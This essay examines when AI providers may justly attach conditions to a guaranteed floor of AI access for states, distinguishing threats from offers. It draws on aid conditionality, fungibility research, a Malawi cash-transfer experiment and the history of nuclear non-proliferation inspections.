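Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they don't comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. Applying these definitions requires a point of comparison, which Robert Nozick called the baseline in a 1969 article. The baseline could be what would normally happen or what morally ought to happen.

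Comparing a proposal with what would normally happen usually gives the same result as comparing it with what ought to happen. A robber who says "your money or your life" proposes to leave his victim worse off by either standard. To separate the two standards, Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning. One day the owner promises to skip the next day's beating if the slave does him a favour. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how the slave ought to be treated, because nobody should beat or own him.

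A country that has never had AI access is in a similar position. Suppose a provider says it will supply 36 units of compute, the floor in the earlier example, if the country votes with it at the UN. This is an offer compared with the country's present situation, but if the provider already owes the country those 36 units, it is a threat to keep withholding them.

In symbols, let the baseline be b units. The provider will supply c units if the recipient complies and d units if it refuses. The proposal contains an offer if c is greater than b, and a threat if d is less than b. With a baseline of 36:

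| Units if the state complies | Units if it refuses | What the proposal contains |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 36 | An offer |
| 36 | 0 | A threat |
| 46 | 26 | Both |

If the baseline were zero, none of these would contain a threat.

Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers, which for the slave is the moral one. Critics have objected that a person's preferences shouldn't settle this. In 1987 the political philosopher Alan Wertheimer developed a more demanding account, on which coercion requires both that the proposal is wrongful and that the victim is morally entitled to give in to it. If someone threatens to trample my flowers unless I kill a stranger, the threat is wrongful but I have no excuse for killing. If he threatens to cut off my arm unless I damage a car, I may damage the car. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's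 *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer also allowed for several baselines, with the choice depending on what is at issue.

This matters for judging governments that comply. A minister who betrays an ally to keep the country's hospitals running may have been coerced, but one who does it to keep a slightly faster chatbot has only been tempted, even if the provider's threat was wrongful in both cases.

### Why the floor is different

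The central argument about conditions applies this distinction to a guaranteed floor:

1. Providers owe the floor to the people of the recipient state.
2. Withholding what one owes in order to extract something is a threat.
3. So conditions on the floor need a special justification, while conditions on access above it can be fair offers.

The conclusion allows some conditions on the floor, because threats can be justified. For example, a police officer can properly threaten to shoot a gunman unless he drops his weapon.

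The second premise also covers fewer conditions than it may seem to. If the claim belongs to citizens and their government only receives the access on their behalf, donors can put conditions on the government without denying the citizens anything, as the philosopher Cécile Fabre argues in *Economic Statecraft*. A solicitor who holds an inheritance for a child might pay the school directly because the child's uncle gambles. The uncle may feel insulted, but the solicitor has withheld nothing from the child. Similarly, a provider that reserves a clinic's tokens for the clinic delivers what it owes.

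The same reasoning rules out other conditions. According to Hecht's (2020) review of *Economic Statecraft*, Fabre holds that resources the affluent owe to people in need already belong to those people, and the affluent are merely trustees. A trustee may make sure that the property reaches its owner, but can't ask for a favour before handing it over. A rich state therefore can't ask for a UN vote in return for the floor.

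Fabre's defence of conditions covers development aid but not emergency relief. Some uses of AI, such as flood warnings, count as emergency relief, and a provider should hardly ever put conditions on those.

Above the floor, a provider has far more freedom. Harry Frankfurt, who defended the sufficiency view, objected to Nozick's use of the normal course of events as a baseline. As the course handout *Coercion* (2026) explains, a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than before, but he is making a worse offer, not a threat. Similarly, a developer that charges a bank more for its best model isn't threatening the bank, provided it has made no promise about the price.

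But a provider can make a threat look like an offer. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leading state could introduce controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease them in return for concessions. The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer is coercive if the person making it also keeps the recipient from something better, as when an employer offers a badly paid job while preventing the worker from finding another. An export ban followed by a conditional licence fits this description well. The licence should then be compared with what the recipient could have bought without the ban, even if nobody owes the recipient any access above the floor.

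Conditions that require political alignment are questionable even when they are genuine offers. If a government sells its UN vote for extra compute, both sides may be content, but the other members are left with a decision that was bought. Asking for a tariff cut in return for access raises fewer such concerns, and states routinely exchange trade concessions.

### If nothing is owed

People who deny the first premise can reply that AI companies and rich states owe nothing to people abroad, so any access is a gift or a sale, and the provider can set the terms. Nozick would have been sympathetic. According to *Coercive Wage Offers*, he thought that whether people act voluntarily when others limit their choices depends on whether those others had the right to act as they did. On that view, a developer with full rights over its model would coerce nobody by refusing to share it.

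This reply is strongest before access begins. Once a clinic has come to rely on a model, cutting it off makes people worse off than they would normally be. Zimmerman defines threats by comparison with the normal course of events so that nobody has to settle contested questions of justice first. On his account, "vote with us or lose your access" would be a threat to that clinic's country even if the access had begun as charity.

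A state that guarantees a floor of access by treaty also can't defend new conditions later by saying that it never had to help, though it could have insisted on those conditions when it signed. In 1985 the United States declared a general trade embargo on Nicaragua, with which it had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1956. In *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to three that the embargo breached that treaty. The court also found unlawful intervention, but that finding concerned American support for armed rebels.

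Even then, some terms would be wrong. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who offers to pay for a child's life-saving treatment if the child's mother has sex with him. He didn't cause the illness, and on some views he owes her nothing. Feinberg called this a coercive offer because it leaves her no acceptable choice. Others would call it exploitation, but hardly anyone thinks it is fine. A provider that trades medical AI for political obedience does something less vile, but it too uses the other side's desperation to obtain something that shouldn't be for sale.

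If rich states owe help to the poor in general but not to any particular country, they may choose recipients who accept their terms. Under a guaranteed floor, they can no longer choose recipients this way.

Denying the first premise therefore makes most use and safety conditions easy to defend, and some policy conditions too. It doesn't permit everything.

### What can justify a condition on the floor

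#### Harm to third parties

No one's claim to AI access covers help with attacking other people. If a government uses its access to break into a neighbour's hospitals, the provider can stop that use without denying anyone what they are owed. Providers can set safety conditions for the same reason, since criminals could do equal damage with a stolen account. But a security rule that requires ten specialists would exclude a state that has three, so providers should either set rules that recipients can afford to meet or pay for compliance.

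Harm to third parties justifies a condition on access only if the harm comes from the access. A provider that suspended medical AI until a country closed its coal plants would be using the guaranteed floor as leverage, even though coal plants harm third parties. The justification is also weaker if the user could cause the same harm with a free open-weight model.

#### The recipient's own people

Governments can use AI against the people whom shared access is meant to benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base one of their arguments for sharing on human rights, and accordingly hold that uses of AI that enable more extensive surveillance by authoritarian states should be restricted. On Fabre's account, a provider has a duty not to supply resources to those who would use them to violate rights, so it may be required, not just permitted, to impose conditions.

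Fabre would go further, because she thinks donors may use conditions to enforce human rights generally, as long as the conditions are necessary, proportionate and reasonably effective. A government could lose access for torturing prisoners even if it didn't use AI to do it. Such a condition is much harder to defend for a floor, because the provider would be withholding what it owes to patients in order to influence how their government treats prisoners.

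#### Keeping aid to its purpose

A provider that pays for school tutoring can object if officials sell the accounts. Hecht adds a reason that doesn't depend on the provider's wishes. There is rarely enough aid for everyone, so waste makes other people wait longer. A provider could reasonably move unused tokens to another country, after checking that a power cut wasn't the reason they went unused.

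Hecht takes the idea further, arguing that donors may demand reforms that make a recipient more likely to become a donor itself. If state X gets help and equally poor state Y doesn't, Y has an interest in X growing rich enough to pass something on. But almost any economic policy affects growth, so donors could use this argument to control X's budget. Hecht acknowledges that it would bring back the more intrusive conditions of the past. For a floor, it is safer to confine this justification to clear waste and theft, which would not include a school using spare tokens to write its newsletter.

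#### Not wanting to be complicit

An AI company may not want to take part in a government's crimes, whether or not withdrawing would help the victims. That wish deserves respect when the company's own product is used to commit them. It is a reason to close the secret police's account, but not to close a clinic's or to demand reforms before reopening either account.

Fabre thinks that under uncertainty, a state should generally be more reluctant to do harm by imposing sanctions than to allow harm by leaving trade alone. In his review of her book, Christian Barry doubts that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is so clear here. A state that lets its companies buy a tyrant's oil also protects their ownership of it, which helps to keep the tyrant in power. The point applies even more clearly to a company that runs an AI model for a tyrant, because it contributes to what he does with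 the model. But if clinics have come to depend on the service, the company would also be partly responsible for any harm caused by withdrawing it.

Each kind of condition therefore has to meet a different test:

| Condition | On the floor | Above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Justified against serious harm or diversion | Usually fair |
| Safety | Justified if recipients can afford to comply | Usually fair |
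| Unrelated policy | Very hard to justify | Fair if the recipient can easily refuse |
| Political alignment | Not justified | Doubtful, because it affects other states |

### Sovereignty, paternalism and double standards

Conditions let outsiders influence how a country governs itself. Dennis and colleagues see a basic tension between such conditions and benefit sharing, which is meant to promote self-determination. They cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries accepted in order to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Its restrictions improved security but also entrenched an inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which has caused growing resentment.

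Fabre replies that the members of a political community seldom all agree. When a government persecutes some of its citizens, the officials who object to a condition in the nation's name may be the people the condition is meant to restrain. The reply is convincing when a condition protects dissidents and persecuted minorities, who are also part of the nation whose self-determination is at stake. It is less convincing in a dispute over whether schools should use AI to teach arithmetic, because a provider has no better claim than the government to know what citizens want.

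A similar objection is that conditions are paternalistic because outsiders are imposing what they think is good for people. It would be paternalistic to stop adults, for their own good, from asking a chatbot for advice on traditional medicine, but not to stop a ministry from spying on its citizens, because that protects them from somebody else. Fabre concedes that donors have often been arrogant and made mistakes because they ignored local knowledge. When people can reasonably disagree about which policy would best fulfil human rights, she thinks donors should defer to the communities they are helping.

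Barry isn't sure that this fits the rest of her theory. A donor can accept that a disagreement is reasonable and still believe that the evidence favours its own view. If rights are at stake, it seems odd for the donor to fund the policy it thinks is worse out of deference. But a donor in Washington won't have to live with a mistaken policy in Lilongwe, and is more likely than a local nurse to misjudge how a clinic works. These are good reasons for the donor to defer on most questions, but not on whether to jail journalists.

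The objection about double standards is the hardest to answer. A rich state may buy facial recognition for its own police and sell similar systems to allies, then tell a poor state that it will lose access if it uses AI for surveillance. Fabre gives a parallel from the 1990s, when French governments demanded democratic reforms in return for aid while selling weapons to dictators. She argues that hypocrites can sometimes be justified in enforcing human rights. That seems right, since a dissident who escapes arrest has no reason to care whether the state that protected her is consistent.

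Hypocrisy is still evidence about motives. If a provider enforces a rule only against countries that buy from its rivals, the rule is probably a condition on political alignment presented as a condition on use. Providers could remove much of the suspicion by setting the same terms for comparable users everywhere, including their own governments, and by letting someone else judge breaches. Both steps matter especially for former colonial powers. Fabre thinks these powers have an even stricter duty to put human rights conditions on the aid they owe as reparation, because they must not contribute to new wrongs against the same people. But their former subjects have the least reason to trust them to judge whether those conditions have been met.

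### A model from the law of war

Article 23 of the Fourth Geneva Convention (1949) sets out when a state may block essential goods because the wrong people might get them. It requires states to let medical supplies through to civilians, even an enemy's, but protects food and clothing only for children under fifteen, expectant mothers and maternity cases. A state may refuse passage if it has "serious reasons for fearing" that someone will divert the goods, that controls on them won't be effective, or that they will give the enemy's war effort or economy a definite advantage. It may also insist on local supervision by a neutral party.

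A use condition on AI could have the same structure. The provider would have to supply the floor unless it had serious reasons to fear diversion to a forbidden use. Mere suspicion or a general dislike of the recipient government would not be enough. The provider could ask for supervision.

The third exception shows how such a rule can fail. It covers goods that free the enemy's own resources for other purposes, as almost any gift does to some extent. Economists call this fungibility. *Protecting civilians in good faith* (2025), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes the ICRC's new 2025 commentary on the Convention, which warns that a broad reading of the exception "would allow virtually any consignment to be blocked". Powerful states had insisted on the loopholes in 1949 because they weren't ready to give up deprivation as a weapon.

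The law has since become stricter. Just Security's *Significantly Diminished* explains that the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects a wider range of supplies for all civilians in need and omits the old exceptions. The ICRC considers this customary law, which also binds states outside the protocol. A state keeps a limited right of control, so it can inspect a convoy and require supervision, but its procedures mustn't amount to a refusal. It can't turn goods away merely because no neutral state is available to supervise, since the Red Cross or another impartial organisation can do so instead.

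This later version is a better model for AI because it makes supervision the normal response to a risk of diversion and refusal a last resort. Article 23 also gave the blocking state too much discretion, because it depended on whether that state was "satisfied" about the risks. An AI provider that judged for itself whether its fears were justified would have too much discretion as well, and an independent panel could reduce it.

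The comparison has limits. These rules concern goods that somebody else is sending, while a floor requires the provider to supply the access itself. The closer parallel is a government that stops a willing company from serving foreigners, as the United States did in June 2026. The protocol's rules also cover humanitarian relief, while most AI access is commercial, and the commentary implies that commercial shipments still fall under the old Article 23. But a provider that runs a model on its own servers can act after a breach, whereas a state loses control of a truck of medicine once it has crossed the border. The provider therefore has less reason to refuse in advance, unless the recipient is asking for a copy of the weights.

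### Clinics and dissidents

Suppose a government uses AI in 400 clinics, and its secret police use the same provider's model to identify who attended a protest. If the accounts are separate, the provider should close the police account and keep serving the clinics, so that patients are unaffected. All four justifications support this.

Free medical AI might then benefit the police indirectly. If the government had budgeted $5 million for medical AI, it can now spend that money on surveillance. If it had never planned to buy medical AI, the free service frees up no money. The provider could require the government to keep its own health spending at the previous level, which would be far less harmful than closing the clinics. How well governments keep such promises is a practical question about aid.

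The problem is worse if the clinics themselves become part of the surveillance. Officers might search patient notes for people who came in with rubber-bullet injuries. The clinics' own tool is then being used for the abuse, so the provider can't solve the problem by closing another account. It could switch the clinics to a version that stores no names or sends nothing to a central server. If the ministry insisted on having the records, the provider would be justified in refusing to run a system that collects them, while continuing to offer the safer version.

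If a ministry holds its own copy of the model, the provider has none of these options. The more likely such abuse is, the stronger the case for supplying clinics with a narrow medical tool instead of the weights of a general-purpose model.

### A minority left out

Another government provides AI tutors in every school except those that serve an unpopular minority. The majority's children use their access properly and are entitled to it. Taking it away would be levelling down, because it would leave everyone equally badly off without helping the minority.

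A better response would be to deliver the minority's share separately. If the country has 20 million people and two million belong to the minority, their share of the modest token allowance priced earlier would cost $9.6 million of the $96 million annual total. The provider could withhold that part from the government and offer it through the minority's own schools, charities or phones. It could also refuse to fund extras for the majority until the government stopped excluding the minority.

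The answer changes if the AI itself excludes people. A model that decides who gets food aid and is instructed to reject one ethnic group does harm through its ordinary operation. The provider should stop running it, even though the majority benefits, and help the country return to a fair manual system so that nobody misses a meal.

Donors faced a related dilemma over Uganda's laws against homosexuality. They could show that they took the persecution seriously by threatening to suspend aid. But if much of the public supports a law, the threat may not change it, and people may blame the minority for the lost money. A provider should therefore ask members of the excluded group what they want before it acts on their behalf.

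### A country that defends itself

In the third case, a small democracy is invaded and uses its AI access to protect its power grid from hackers and to plan air defences. Both uses are lawful. The justifications based on third parties and complicity don't apply, at least while its forces obey the laws of war, because stopping an attack doesn't wrong the attacker.

Using AI to protect the power grid from cyberattack is an easy case, because a sensible floor already includes cyberdefence. Air defence is a harder one. Diverting a clinic's tokens to an artillery unit takes them from patients, however just the war is, so the provider can insist that they stay in the clinic. But the provider isn't entitled to cut off the clinic because the army has bought AI elsewhere, and the army's field hospital should keep its access too. Just Security notes that medical supplies for wounded soldiers must be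 let through, and argues that supplies for healthy soldiers should be as well, since an unvaccinated soldier can infect civilians.

A company may reasonably refuse to sell access above the floor to anyone for military use. But if it serves its own country's armed forces and forbids all military use by a poor state under attack, it needs to justify the difference. A fear that a weak army would lose control of the system would be a legitimate safety concern. Wanting to stay on good terms with the invader would not be a good reason, because the victim would suffer for the company's benefit.

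### Who loses when access stops

Withdrawing access from a whole country rarely hurts the people who broke the rules. Ministers can buy another service or use a private account abroad, while a rural nurse can't. Rao and Breitegger, legal advisers at the ICRC, describe a similar problem in wars in *Reaffirming the obligation to protect medical facilities and support their functioning* (2025). Tighter restrictions on supplies can leave a hospital without the medicines, equipment and basic services it needs, even when nobody attacks it. Sanctions can also make abuses worse. Devpolicy's *The human rights effect of economic sanctions* (2023) reports evidence that targeted governments respond with more political repression.

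Withdrawing AI would probably affect repression much less than blocking a country's trade, but it would be similarly unfair to patients. Fabre accepts that innocent people may sometimes have to bear burdens to prevent a greater evil, but she favours narrow measures against those who, on strong evidence, have contributed significantly to abuses. For AI, that means suspending an account before cutting off a ministry, and cutting off a ministry before cutting off a country.

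If citizens hold the claim, a provider can also deliver access without going through their government, for example by giving accounts directly to hospitals, working through charities, or putting a small model on health workers' phones. Fabre explicitly allows donors to bypass a state that fails to act responsibly. This also avoids the main unfairness of withdrawal, because patients keep their access even though the ministry loses control over it.

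But the government still controls the territory. It can shut down the network, seize the phones or arrest the nurses who use them, so the people receiving help should decide whether the risk is acceptable. Parallel services may also draw skilled staff away from public clinics. Where the government is merely inefficient, that would do lasting damage to institutions its people will need later. A provider should therefore bypass governments that persecute or steal, but try to work with those that are only inefficient.

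Sometimes there is no safe way to provide access. Suppose every clinic reports to the secret police, who can read whatever the staff type, and an offline tool isn't good enough. The provider then has to weigh the added benefit of access against the added harm. If access prevents hundreds of deaths a year and gives the police little that a free model wouldn't, the provider should probably continue. If patients are being arrested because of what the system records, the provider should stop, even though other patients will lose a service they were entitled to.

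## What conditions on aid and nuclear technology achieved

Cutting off clinics' access to AI to restrain a government can be worth the harm to patients only if conditions change what governments do. Lenders have set conditions on aid on a large scale since the 1980s, and suppliers of nuclear technology have set them since the 1950s, so there is a long record to examine.

### Reforms in exchange for loans

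In the 1980s the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that can't pay their foreign bills, began lending widely in return for economic reforms. A borrower might have to cut subsidies, sell state companies or open its markets to imports.

In *The Evolution of Aid Conditionality*, Guillaumont, Boussichas and Dsouza (2023) review twenty years of research on aid conditions. They judge the record of economic conditions rather negative. They find the record of conditions on democracy and human rights ambiguous, partly because researchers struggle to separate the effects of the conditions from those of the aid projects that came with them. In *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques draw on 21 recent studies and the IMF's own research. They conclude that IMF programmes have become better at raising growth but still don't solve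 the shortages of foreign currency that lead countries to borrow. They also link the programmes to more poverty, inequality and newborn deaths, though some of that may come from the crises that sent countries to the IMF.

The recent reviews still rely on older work to explain why governments keep or break their promises. Dollar and Svensson (2000), in *What Explains the Success or Failure of Structural Adjustment Programmes?*, examined 220 reform programmes that the World Bank supported between 1980 and 1995. The Bank's independent evaluators had judged whether each government carried out its reforms, and rated 36% of the programmes as failures. Dollar and Svensson also had data on the Bank's own actions for 182 of the programmes.

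| | Successful programmes | Failed programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Democratically elected government | 50% | 32% |
| Average number of government crises | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Conditions in the loan | 45 | 44 |
| Size of the loan | $160 million | $153 million |
| Staff weeks spent on supervision | 69 | 101 |

Failed reform programs had as many loan conditions as successful ones, and they received more supervision because World Bank staff spent extra time on loans that had already gone wrong. Dollar and Svensson corrected for this by using features of a country, such as its population, that affected how much work the Bank put in but not whether reform succeeded. After the correction, nothing under the Bank's control had a measurable effect on the outcome.

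Domestic politics helped predict success. Other things being equal, a newly elected government had about a 95% chance of success, compared with about 65% for an authoritarian leader who had been in power for 13 years. Predictions based on the political variables were right 75% of the time, a modest improvement on the roughly 64% achieved by guessing "success" every time.

The study acknowledges a larger limit. Every programme in it came with a loan, so it couldn't show whether the offer of money persuaded any government to start reforming. It could only show that extra conditions and supervision didn't rescue a programme once it had begun.

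Long lists of conditions may even do harm. Between 1980 and 2015 the IMF ran 763 programmes, of which 512 broke off at some point and 291 never resumed, according to The Conversation. In *Unimplementable by design?*, Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis (2021) analysed the programmes that began before 2010 and found that those with more binding conditions at the start were more likely to break down permanently. The IMF may impose more conditions on countries whose programmes are likely to fail anyway, so they also used differences in the number of conditions that arose from how many countries were borrowing at the time, which no single borrower controls. With this adjustment, they estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of conditions made permanent breakdown at least 11.5% more likely, compared with 2.4% in the simpler analysis.

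Their explanation is that the IMF department that knows the country drafts the programme, other departments add conditions on their own subjects, and staff would rather accept the additions than take a dispute to their superiors. One loan to Indonesia had 117 conditions, and the IMF's own historian said nobody had expected Indonesia to meet them all.

Dollar and Svensson found that the number of conditions made no difference to whether reforms happened. Reinsberg and his co-authors found that lenders were more likely to break off programmes with more conditions. The findings are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes, and neither result gives a lender a reason to add conditions.

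### Why lenders keep paying

In the 1980s the World Bank made four reform loans to Zambia, worth $212 million in total. The Bank's evaluators later judged that three of the four had failed, but the Bank had cancelled less than 2% of the money.

Svensson (2003), in *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done*, attributes the failure of conditional aid to the way agencies budget. They first decide how much each country will get, and only later check whether it has kept its promises. By then no other country has a claim on the money, so an official who withholds it is left with an unspent budget, which may shrink the following year. Svensson proposes that donors promise one sum to a group of countries and divide it according to performance. If two countries were competing for $100 million and one broke its word, the donor could give the withheld money to the other.

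Voters both pay for and use ordinary public services, which puts some pressure on governments to run them well. Svensson points out in *The institutional economics of foreign aid* (2006) that with aid, the taxpayers and the beneficiaries live in different countries. A Zambian farmer can't vote out a donor that keeps funding a failed programme, and a Swedish taxpayer is unlikely to hear that it failed.

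Compassion, like bad budgeting, makes a donor's threat to stop aid less credible. Stopping aid usually hurts poor people first, so a donor that cares about them is tempted to keep paying even when the government doesn't meet the conditions. A government that knows this can ignore the threat.

Donors also treat their allies more leniently. Guillaumont and colleagues cite research which found that World Bank payments depended on the quality of a borrower's economic policies, except in countries that voted with the United States at the UN. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques report that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders are more likely to get loans with milder conditions.

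A recipient with another lender can refuse conditions more easily. One estimate in the Guillaumont review is that World Bank loans carry 15% fewer conditions for each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid. But Chinese loans also have demanding terms. A study of about a hundred of the contracts found that they often let the lender cancel the loan or demand early repayment at its discretion.

When a penalty does take effect, it can leave the borrower needing another loan from the same lender. In a separate paper, Reinsberg, Stubbs and Kentikelenis (2021) found that interrupted IMF programmes frighten investors and raise a government's borrowing costs. With few other lenders left, the country eventually returns to the IMF.

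### Fungibility

A government can comply with a condition on aid and still defeat its purpose, because resources are fungible: the aid frees the government's own resources for the use the donor forbade. Suppose a government plans to spend $10 million on clinics, and a donor gives it another $4 million that it may spend only on clinics. If total spending on clinics rises to $14 million, the aid has done what the donor wanted. If it rises only to $11 million, the government has moved $3 million of its own money elsewhere. The share diverted is 1 − ΔS/A, where A is the amount of aid and ΔS is the increase it causes in spending on its intended purpose. Here that share is 75%. An audit of the donated money would not detect the diversion, because all $4 million went to clinics.

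Devarajan and Swaroop report in *The implications of foreign aid fungibility for development assistance* that aid for important social and economic sectors often replaces money that governments would have spent on them anyway. But estimates of how much governments divert vary widely.

In *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, a 1998 article, Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu used annual figures for 1971 to 1990. They found that aid was not fungible overall in their main sample of 14 developing countries, meaning that governments spent it on top of their own revenue instead of using it to cut taxes. The result did not hold in a larger sample. It also concerns only total spending, and a government can spend all its aid while moving its own money from schools to the army. In *Foreign aid's impact on public spending*, the same economists estimated that about 75 cents of each aid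 dollar went to running costs and 25 cents to investment. They found that governments that got cheap loans for farming, education or energy moved some of their own money out of those sectors, but that loans for transport and communications were spent on those sectors as donors intended.

Countries also differ in whether they divert aid from its intended use. Pack and Pack (1993) found that the Dominican Republic shifted aid between categories against donors' wishes, although their earlier work on Indonesia had found no such diversion. *What does aid to Africa finance?* (Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop, 1999) found that African governments diverted part of the aid they received for particular sectors. Diversion was more likely where there were more donors, possibly because monitoring was harder.

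In *Unintended Consequences* (2007), Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler compared aid and military spending across countries and estimated that about 11% of aid ended up in military budgets. Many African countries received several times more aid than they spent on defence, so the diverted aid made up a much larger share of their military spending. At that rate, a government that received $1 billion in aid and spent $275 million on its army would be diverting $110 million, or 40% of the army's budget. Collier and Hoeffler put the figure for Africa as a whole at around 40%. They tried to allow for the possibility that dangerous conditions attract both aid and weapons, but the estimate is rough because official figures on military spending are often unreliable.

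Later research on education and health suggests that some earlier estimates of how much aid governments divert were too high, because much aid never passes through the recipient's budget. Suppose a donor pays $3 million directly to foreign teacher trainers while the government keeps spending $10 million of its own on schools. The schools now receive $13 million in resources, but the government's accounts still show $10 million. A researcher who looks for the $3 million in those accounts will conclude that officials diverted all of it. When researchers separated this kind of aid from the rest, they found little sign that it displaced governments' own spending on schools or health.

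Fungibility is therefore a real problem, but how serious it is depends on the country, the sector and the form of the aid. A donor that wants to know whether it is indirectly paying for an army has to look at the government's whole budget, which is far more intrusive than inspecting a clinic.

### Cash for schoolgirls in Malawi

Donors and governments also put conditions on individuals, and the evidence on these is much cleaner because researchers can assign the conditions at random. *Cash or Condition?* (2011), by Sarah Baird, Craig McIntosh and Berk Özler, reports an experiment with unmarried girls and young women aged 13 to 22 in Zomba, a poor district in southern Malawi. In some areas, those still at school and their parents got cash every month only if the girl attended at least 80% of school days. In others, families got similar payments with no conditions, and in a third group of areas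 they got nothing. The payments were about $10 a month and lasted two years.

The condition helped keep girls in school, as intended. Unconditional cash also reduced dropout, but only 43% as much as conditional cash did. Girls in the conditional group scored better in English reading. The difference in enrollment between the two kinds of payment appeared only when the researchers asked the girls' teachers, not when they asked the girls themselves.

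Unconditional cash, however, did more than conditional cash to reduce pregnancy and marriage. By the end of the programme, girls in the unconditional group were 27% less likely to have been pregnant and 44% less likely to have married than girls who received nothing. Conditional cash made no significant difference to either. The whole advantage of unconditional cash came from girls who had left school. They kept receiving payments, so they were under less pressure to marry for financial support, while dropouts in the conditional group lost their payments.

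In a follow-up, the same researchers found that the effects on pregnancy and marriage faded soon after the payments ended. In a separate group of girls who had left school before the programme began, the conditional offer had more lasting effects, including more schooling and fewer births.

A condition can therefore help change a particular behaviour, and most of the girls who met this one lost nothing by it. But a floor exists to protect people who are badly off, and those who fail a condition are often worse off than those who meet it. Making help depend on attendance, skill or good results would tend to deny the floor to the people it was meant for. This is a reason not to make individuals earn their minimum, but it applies much less to a rule against harming others, because a school dropout can follow that rule as easily as anyone else.

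### Reactors in exchange for promises

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that countries with nuclear technology should share it for electricity, farming and medicine. His Atoms for Peace programme supplied research reactors and training to dozens of countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects peaceful uses, followed in 1957.

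Early promises were often vague. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but nobody had the right to inspect it. On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from CIRUS and called it peaceful. The claim had some basis, because the United States had spent years studying nuclear explosions as a way to dig canals and harbours. Canada had warned India that it would regard any explosion as a breach, and it cut off nuclear cooperation, but by then India had the plutonium and the skills.

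The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, was a much more exact bargain. Article IV recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. In return, Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. It also forbids members to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any country without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can inspect the material involved. India never joined, so its test did not violate the treaty, though it did break an understanding with its suppliers.

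India's nuclear test in 1974 led suppliers to act together. Seven of them, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London in 1975 and agreed on common export rules, which they published in 1978. The group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Also in 1978, the United States passed a law requiring most customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, not just those the United States had supplied. The group adopted a similar rule in 1992.

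These rules, too, could be bypassed or waived. When the American law stopped fuel deliveries to India's Tarapur power station, France supplied the fuel instead. In 2008 the group exempted India from the rule on full inspections, largely at Washington's urging. India, whose nuclear test had led to the tighter rules, now had better terms than many countries that had obeyed them.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann used more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries, signed from 1950 to 2000, to test whether peaceful nuclear assistance spreads weapons. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced a military threat. The assistance gave them materials and trained people, which made a weapons programme cheaper.

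Governments that already want a bomb may seek out civilian help, which would produce the same pattern even if the help changed nothing. Fuhrmann tried to account for this, but statistics can't fully capture secret intentions. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons. He argues that such programmes attract attention and that countries relying on foreign fuel have more to lose from sanctions. Miller and Fuhrmann studied different things, since many of Fuhrmann's agreements had nothing to do with power stations. Civilian help probably makes a bomb easier to build, but inspections and continued dependence on suppliers make it riskier to try.

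### What inspectors achieved

In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Laboratory analysis of samples taken by inspectors showed that it had done so several times. Detecting this didn't stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Inspection in Iraq first failed and later succeeded. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and throughout the 1980s the IAEA checked the sites Iraq had declared while the country worked on a bomb at others. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers uncovered the secret programme and dismantled it. In March 2003 the agency told the UN Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revival. The United States invaded anyway, and its own search afterwards confirmed the inspectors' finding. The failure in the 1980s also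 led the IAEA to design a stronger inspection agreement, which many states have accepted since 1997.

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, took them apart and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then opened its records and sites so inspectors could conclude that it had accounted for its nuclear material. Inspection was valuable here because it let an honest government prove it had given up its weapons.

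Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared would have them by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, but nobody can say how much it contributed, because many countries either never wanted a bomb or relied on an American promise to defend them.

### What made conditions hold

| Case | Measurable act | Independent inspection | Credible penalty | Recipient's own agreement | Result |
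|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank loans to Zambia, 1980s | Partly | Mostly afterwards | No | Doubtful | Three of four programmes failed |
| Schoolgirls in Malawi | Yes, attendance | Yes, by schools | Yes | Yes, families could decline | Fewer dropped out |
| CIRUS reactor in India | No | No | Weak | To an undefined promise | Nuclear test |
| Iraq after 1991 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Programme dismantled |
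| South Africa after 1991 | Yes | Yes | Hardly needed | Yes | Disarmament confirmed |

Choosing which act to measure is difficult. Dijkstra (2023), in *Payment by Results in Aid*, reviewed 48 sources on schemes in which donors pay only after a recipient achieves agreed results, and found that the schemes had mixed success. They seemed to add most when they led companies to supply things such as water or power to poor people, because a new connection is easy to count. In education, a donor can reward enrolment, which a ministry can influence but which doesn't guarantee learning, or reward learning itself, which depends on much that the ministry doesn't control. Larger rewards also give people more reason to falsify the figures, so the schemes need independent checks.

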